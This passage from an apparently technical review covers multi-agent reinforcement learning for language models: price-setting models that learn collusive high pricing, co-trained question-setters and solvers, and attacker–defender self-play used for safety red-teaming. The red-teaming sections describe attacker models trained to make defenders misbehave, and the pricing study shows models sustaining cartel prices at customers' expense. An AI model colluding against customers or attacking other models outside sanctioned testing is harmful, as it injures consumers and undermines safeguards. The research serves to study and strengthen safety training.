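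*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) examined what models learn from different opponents. In the main experiments, Qwen3-0.6B sets prices for one of two competing firms. The firms cooperate by both charging high prices, at their customers' expense, but either can gain by undercutting the other. On the study's profit index, 0 is the profit at the competitive equilibrium and 1 is the profit the firms would share as a monopoly.

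The researchers wanted to know whether a model would punish a rival that undercut it. They copied a running market, forced one firm to cut its price by 10% in the copy, and compared the other firm's next price in the two versions. These are the results of one run for each type of training:

| Opponent during training | Profit index with its own copy | Share of a rival's price cut that it matches |
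|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.10 | 0% |
| A rival that plays tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0% |
| A rival that repeatedly undercuts | 0.96 | 100% |

In self-play, the model learned to set its price a fixed amount above its costs and ignore its rival. Against tit-for-tat, it learned to keep prices high because cuts brought retaliation, but it never learned to retaliate. It learned to match price cuts only when trained against a cheater. Two models trained against tit-for-tat earn high profits together, but either could gain by cutting its price because the other wouldn't respond. We expect their prices to fall if they continue to train together.

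Ordinary self-play doesn't produce reciprocity, partly because a copy of the model never cheats systematically, so the model gets little experience of situations where punishment would be useful. Even training against a cheating rival did not reliably teach reciprocity. Undercutting the trained model by 10% clearly lost money in only four of nine runs, and small cuts could still be profitable.

None of the models learned to deter the cheater with a price war, although doing so would have increased their profits. They rarely tried one, so training had little to reinforce. When the researchers forced price wars into the training games, the models learned to use them. In three of four runs, however, they did so mostly in situations like those where price wars had been forced.

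Training also had to give the model credit for profit in later rounds. A model trained against the cheater on current-round profit alone had a profit index of 0.08 and barely responded to price cuts.

### How much can a few runs show?

The evidence that models drift towards defection in these settings is fairly strong, because the drift appears in several games, model families and training algorithms. The success rates are much less certain. If we treat runs as independent samples, ten identical outcomes in ten runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a different outcome in up to about a quarter of runs. For five identical outcomes in five runs, the limit is about 45%. Two failures in eight Advantage Alignment runs are consistent with a failure rate from 3% to 65%.

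Averages over runs can also hide cycles, as they did in Galla's simulations. Suppose the chance of cooperating in each of eight runs swings between 10% and 90%, and the runs are out of step. Their average would typically swing only about 14 percentage points either side of 50%. With a little smoothing, the models could appear to have settled on a mixed policy.

In the dilemma, any cooperation raises the two players' total payoff above 2, so the naive models' average of 1.00 each means they almost never cooperated in the test games. In matching pennies, the total is always zero, and average payoffs can't distinguish a pair that has settled from one that is cycling. Telling them apart requires each run's action frequencies over time. Piche and colleagues published separate reward curves for their Advantage Alignment seeds, which show that some became greedy.

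The runs were also short. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained each pair for at most about 150,000 rounds, while Goll and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated for about two million steps before they began to oscillate. Language models learn differently from Q-learners, so we can't convert one timescale into the other, but a short run can't rule out a similar late change.

Of the two main studies, the one by Garcia Segura and colleagues trained separate models, but these were small and could only output one-token moves. The other, by Piche and colleagues, let larger models exchange messages, but the two sides shared weights, which made it difficult for them to settle into different roles. A test with larger, separately trained models that can talk to each other would show whether one tends to end up exploiting the other. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) notes that researchers already have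 many suitable mixed-motive environments but use them to evaluate language models rather than train them.

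## Do models in opposed roles settle or keep chasing each other?

In the last section's games, both models had the same choices. Developers also train models in different roles, where one scores by making the other fail. One model may write questions that another must answer, or attack a model that must defend itself. The rewards developers use for these roles are only partly opposed. If they were completely opposed, the game would be zero-sum, and naive learners would tend to circle.

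### What a question-setter and a solver share

R-Zero, a 2025 method for improving reasoning without human-written questions, starts a question-setter and a solver from the same model and trains them in alternation. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, describe its rewards. The solver answers each question several times, and we can call the share of its answers that match the most common one a. The setter then receives

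min(a, 1 − a) if a is between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise

minus a penalty for repeating questions. The solver earns 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. When a is between 0.3 and 0.5, both roles therefore gain if the solver agrees with itself more often. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the solver still gains but the setter loses. The conflict is only over questions that the solver already answers fairly consistently.

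*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the shared and opposed interests more explicitly. One model plays setter, solver and judge. A third of the setter's reward is for difficulty and rises as the solver's average score falls. Another third comes from the judge, for clear and solvable questions, and the rest is for correct formatting. The difficulty reward is opposed to the solver's interest, while the quality reward favours questions on which the solver can earn something. A setter rewarded only for difficulty could do best with questions that have no answer.

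### When an update is out of date

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, argue that training the two roles together is inherently unstable. In their toy model, a question has difficulty d, the solver has ability s, and the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(d − s))

The setter's reward is highest when this chance is ½, so it should aim for d = s, the solver's current limit. But the solver's ability then changes by Δ. The theorem covers questions that are too hard for the current solver by less than Δ. For these questions, a small step that improves the setter's current reward lowers its reward against the next solver.

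For example, let s = 0, d = 0.3 and Δ = 0.5. The solver answers correctly 43% of the time, so the setter lowers the difficulty to d = 0.2, which brings the figure to 45%, closer to ½. But once the solver's ability rises to 0.5, it answers these questions correctly 57% of the time, compared with 55% if the setter had left the difficulty at 0.3. The setter moved the difficulty away from the solver's new limit because it was adjusting to the old one.

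This proves that one update can be out of date, which is much weaker than proving that oscillation lasts. Suppose that each update closes a fraction f of the gap between the questions' difficulty and the solver's current limit. If the solver improves by Δ each time, then

new gap = (1 − f) × gap − Δ

For f between 0 and 1, the gap settles at −Δ/f without oscillating. The theorem's condition can hold at most once, because a gap between 0 and Δ becomes negative at the next update and stays negative. With f = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1, the questions end up a constant 0.5 below the solver's limit. The solver answers 62% of them correctly, and their difficulty rises by 0.1 per round.

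Fan and colleagues' reward has a sharp peak, so fixed-size steps would make the difficulty move back and forth around the solver's limit by about one step. Larger swings require the setter to overshoot. In the formula above, the gap swings above and below its final value when f is between 1 and 2, and the swings grow only when f is above 2.

The toy model also doesn't cycle when the solver's progress depends on the difficulty of the questions, provided updates are small. The change in the gap then depends only on its current value, and a single number that changes smoothly under such a rule can't return to a value it has left. Lasting oscillation therefore needs large updates or something the toy model leaves out, such as a solver that forgets one topic while it learns another. Large updates are plausible in R-Zero because each role trains for many steps while the other stays frozen.

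### Two reproductions of R-Zero

Fan and colleagues also reproduced R-Zero and tested solvers from different rounds on questions from different rounds, using another model's answers as the answer key. Steady progress would have made later questions harder for every solver and later solvers better on every set of questions, but neither pattern held consistently. The third setter's questions were harder, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. Solvers averaged about 44% on questions from their own round, with no trend towards 50%.

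The fourth set was easier for every solver, so the questions themselves must have changed. But this is weak evidence for a cycle, because the sequence harder, easier, harder would occur about 21% of the time if each setter's difficulty were drawn at random.

When Dineen and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds, by contrast, the questions became too easy by the second round and stayed that way. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average score on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4-billion-parameter models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8-billion-parameter ones. The two teams' scores aren't fully comparable, because R-Zero measures agreement among the solver's own answers, and a solver can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

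The reward rule may help explain why the setter got stuck. By the last round, only 6.4% of the questions from the 8-billion-parameter setter fell in the range that earns a difficulty reward. At that rate, all four questions in a training group would miss the range about 77% of the time. Such a group could change the setter only through the repetition penalty and formatting checks.

Settling was the problem in this case. To prevent it, Dineen and colleagues blocked a random part of the setter's vocabulary in each batch, so that it couldn't rely on a few fixed templates. The questions then kept changing after the second round. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the larger solver's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.8%, but lowered the smaller solver's from 38.3% to 36.5%. Blocking 15% raised the smaller solver's accuracy to 39.3%.

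### Training the two in sequence

DARC trains the setter first and the solver second, so neither has to adapt to a partner that is still changing. The setter receives a document and a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and a frozen solver is used to test whether its questions reach that target. The developer then freezes the setter, has it write a full set of questions and trains the solver on them from easy to hard. For the answer key, a copy of the solver that can read the source document answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct.

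The solver's validation score rose steadily during this training. Averaged over nine benchmarks, DARC scored 2.6 to 5.4 points higher than R-Zero, depending on the starting model. Much of that gap may come from the documents, which R-Zero doesn't use. SPICE, which trains both roles together, is a fairer comparison because Fan and colleagues ran it on the same documents. DARC beat it by 2.0 to 2.4 points. The team's ablations removed the document-based answers, the trained setter or the difficulty levels, but none trained the two roles together with everything else unchanged. We therefore don't know how much of the gain comes from training the roles one after the other.

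A setter trained in advance also can't respond as the solver improves. In the toy model, raising the solver's ability by 2 raises its success rate on the hardest questions from 20% to 65%. *INFUSER* (2026) argues that the setter must keep adapting because a solver needs different questions at different stages. But when Fan and colleagues gave DARC's questions to several other solvers, each was less accurate on the hard level than on the easy one. So a fixed order of questions can be useful for more than one solver, even if the exact success rates differ.

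### Longer runs with both roles learning

Chen and colleagues report that their model kept improving for over 250 training steps. With the same batch size, R-Zero had reported improvement over 45 steps for the solver and 15 for the setter. The longer run shows that training both roles together needn't break down quickly. The two set-ups differed, however, so the comparison doesn't show that R-Zero would have failed with more training.

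Chen and colleagues admit a question to the training pool only if the judge scores it at least 0.7 out of 1. Removing this filter lowered average accuracy from 59.9% to 56.2%. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters directly and found that a strict filter kept training stable with every reward tried, while no reward kept it stable without one. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, giving the setter access to correct answers sped up collapse, because the clean questions led the solver to become consistent but wrong sooner.

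Quality filters also matter for open-ended tasks. In *SCOPE* (2026), setters without quality checks drifted to generic tasks unrelated to the source document. Many failures in this kind of training are therefore one-way drifts towards bad questions, and damping the rotation between the two models wouldn't fix them.

Models in opposed roles can keep chasing each other when they have separate weights. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), a single model that both set and solved problems reached a nearly perfect solver reward and stopped being challenged. Giving one setter and one solver separate adapters avoided this, and the solver did better on most benchmarks. The rewards oscillated clearly with four setters and four solvers, and more strongly with eight of each, although the run with eight lasted only 100 steps. The benefits of the largest population varied by benchmark, so stronger oscillation didn't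 reliably mean better learning.

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two separate models whose incentives do not conflict, rewarding each for matching the other's most common answer. The paper analyses a simplified case with one correct answer and one wrong one. If the models' probabilities of being correct add up to more than 1, both learn the correct answer, and if they add up to less than 1, both learn the wrong one. As in the stag hunt, there are two stable outcomes with a saddle between them, and the models do not chase each other. In the experiments, training stayed stable, whereas models that learned from their own majority answers got much worse late in training.

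### Attackers and defenders

Safety training often pairs an attacker that tries to make a model misbehave with a defender that learns to resist. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one set of weights to play both roles, in a system called Self-RedTeam. The main rewards are zero-sum, so the defender gains what the attacker loses. The defender gains when its response is harmless, and also when it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one.

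Other rewards don't set the two roles against each other. Each role earns points for using the required format, and the attacker earns points if its rewritten prompt keeps the harmful or harmless intent of the original. This last reward also helps the defender learn when to answer, because it ensures that the defender sees both kinds of prompt.

The paper proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every prompt, as judged by the reward model, but it doesn't prove that training reaches an equilibrium. In the experiments, averaged over three runs, the defender started poorly and improved steadily while the attacker's success rate fell. The averaging could hide cycles that are out of step between runs.

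Freezing either model made learning look more successful than it was. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate, but 86% of its attempts ended up using the same tactic. When both models were learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attempts. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon resisted nearly all of them, but was less robust on other tests.

In a much larger example, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker at the same time as a group of defenders. The attacker earns a reward only if its attack succeeds and follows the rules of the exercise, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. In many of these tasks the rewards aren't zero-sum, because a defender can resist the attack and still fail at its task, in which case neither side succeeds.

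In a smaller controlled experiment, the attacker's success rate against one defender repeatedly rose, then dipped when the defender learned to resist the current approach. The attacker then found another. The defender's robustness on separate tests rose almost steadily, and it rose faster and ended higher than when the attacker was frozen.

### How a cross-play table separates progress from circling

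A success rate that rises and falls could mean that both sides are improving, or that they keep returning to old strategies. A cross-play table can distinguish the two. We save several versions of each model during training, then have every saved attacker play every saved defender. In this invented example, the numbers are attack success rates:

| Ordered | Early defender | Middle defender | Late defender |
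|---|---|---|---|
| **Early attacker** | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| **Middle attacker** | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| **Late attacker** | 95% | 80% | 50% |

Each attacker does better than earlier ones against every defender, and each defender does better than earlier ones against every attacker. Both sides are improving, even though the success rate between models from the same stage stays at 50%. Now compare this table:

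| Circular | Early defender | Middle defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early attacker** | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| **Middle attacker** | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| **Late attacker** | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Only two cells have changed. Each attacker still beats the previous defender, and each defender still resists the previous attacker. But the late defender is again vulnerable to the early attacker, and the late attacker can no longer beat the early defender. A developer who compared only neighbouring versions would get the same results in both cases.

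For a larger table, we can predict each cell by adding its row and column averages and subtracting the overall average. In the ordered table, the attackers' averages are 25%, 50% and 75%, the overall average is 50%, and no prediction is off by more than 5 percentage points. In the circular table, every average is 50%, and the predictions are off by up to 30 points. Large errors mean that results depend on who meets whom, as in rock-paper-scissors. Real tables can contain both patterns if models become stronger overall while some matchups remain circular.

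A model's win rate against recent versions of itself isn't enough to show whether it is improving or circling, as the SPIRAL experiments of Liu and colleagues illustrate. Their model played zero-sum games against itself for 400 training steps. It beat the version from 16 steps earlier 52.3% of the time near the start and 50.9% near the end. If an advantage of about 51.5% every 16 steps added up as chess ratings do, the final model would beat the first about 80% of the time. If the model were circling, the final version might have no advantage over the first. Win rates against fixed outside opponents are better evidence of progress. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model's average win rate over six games was 18.7% before training and 59.5% after.

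Improvement against one outside opponent also doesn't guarantee broader improvement. When the team trained a model directly against the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its wider performance levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent.

In GPT-Red's cross-play table, later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all saved defenders. The dips in the training curve therefore didn't mean the attacker was merely going back to old strategies, at least over the length of that run.

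Fan and colleagues' test of R-Zero also used a cross-play table, with setters and solvers in place of attackers and defenders. The fourth setter's questions were easier for every solver. If the strategies had formed a pure circle, the questions would have been easier for some solvers and harder for others. This suggests a temporary drop in difficulty more than a circle of strategies.

If a cycle takes 300 steps and the developer saves a model every 300 steps, all the saved versions may behave alike, and the pair will appear to have settled. The developer should save versions more often than the shortest cycle they want to detect. The number of pairings to test grows quickly, since ten versions of each model give 100. A quicker first check is to play the oldest version of each side against the newest version of the other. These two pairings are the cells that differ in the tables above.

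### Pools of past opponents

If a model trains only against the latest opponent, it can forget how to deal with earlier ones. Training against a pool of saved opponents reduces this risk. In the circular table, the early attacker does best against the late defender, succeeding 80% of the time, so training against that defender alone could bring back the old strategy. Against an equal mix of all three defenders, each attacker succeeds 50% of the time, so none of the old strategies has an advantage. A new attacker that succeeded 60% of the time against every defender would do better than all of them.

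GPT-Red's developers found that training against a single defender often made the attacker rely on a narrow set of strategies. In a later test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders with different strengths. Attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. For the final model, they used past defenders, including their most robust ones. For the cooperative models in the previous section, removing earlier versions as opponents made a large difference in only one of three games.

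Training against a pool of past opponents doesn't necessarily damp rotation. In matching pennies, playing against a pool is the same as playing against its average policy, which lags behind the opponent's current policy. A pool therefore makes a model respond to where the opponent has been, whereas extragradient and LookAhead make it respond to where the opponent is heading. Suppose each model plays half its games against the current opponent and half against a running average of past ones that catches up at a rate of 1 per unit of training time. The eigenvalues that govern long-run behaviour are then about 0.58 ± 2.39i, compared with ±4i without the pool. Their real part is positive, so the pair spirals outward even with very small steps.

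In this simple game, each model has only one probability to adjust, so it can't learn a separate reply to each opponent. A language model often can, if it can tell from the opponent's behaviour which one it is facing. This may be why pools are more useful for language models than the calculation suggests.

Training against a pool can also fail to settle when interests are partly shared. A model that always plays the best reply to an equal mix of all past opponents is using fictitious play, which never settles in Shapley's game. A developer using a pool should therefore still check the cross-play table.

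The main drawback of training against a pool of opponents is that it requires more games. A batch of 128 games split among nine opponents gives about 14 games against each, so the estimate of how to improve against any one of them is noisier. The developer must also store the old models and run them during training. Self-RedTeam, which has no pool and uses one set of weights, already took 44–48% longer than training only the defender on fixed attacks. GPT-Red's final run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, although the pool accounts for only part of that.

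Some of the extra games also teach the model very little. If an attacker beats an old defender 95% of the time, it wins all eight games in a group about 66% of the time. With a group baseline and a reward that depends only on success, those groups produce no update. The developer can save computation by choosing opponents that the model beats about half the time, but should occasionally bring back the easy ones to check that the model can still beat them.
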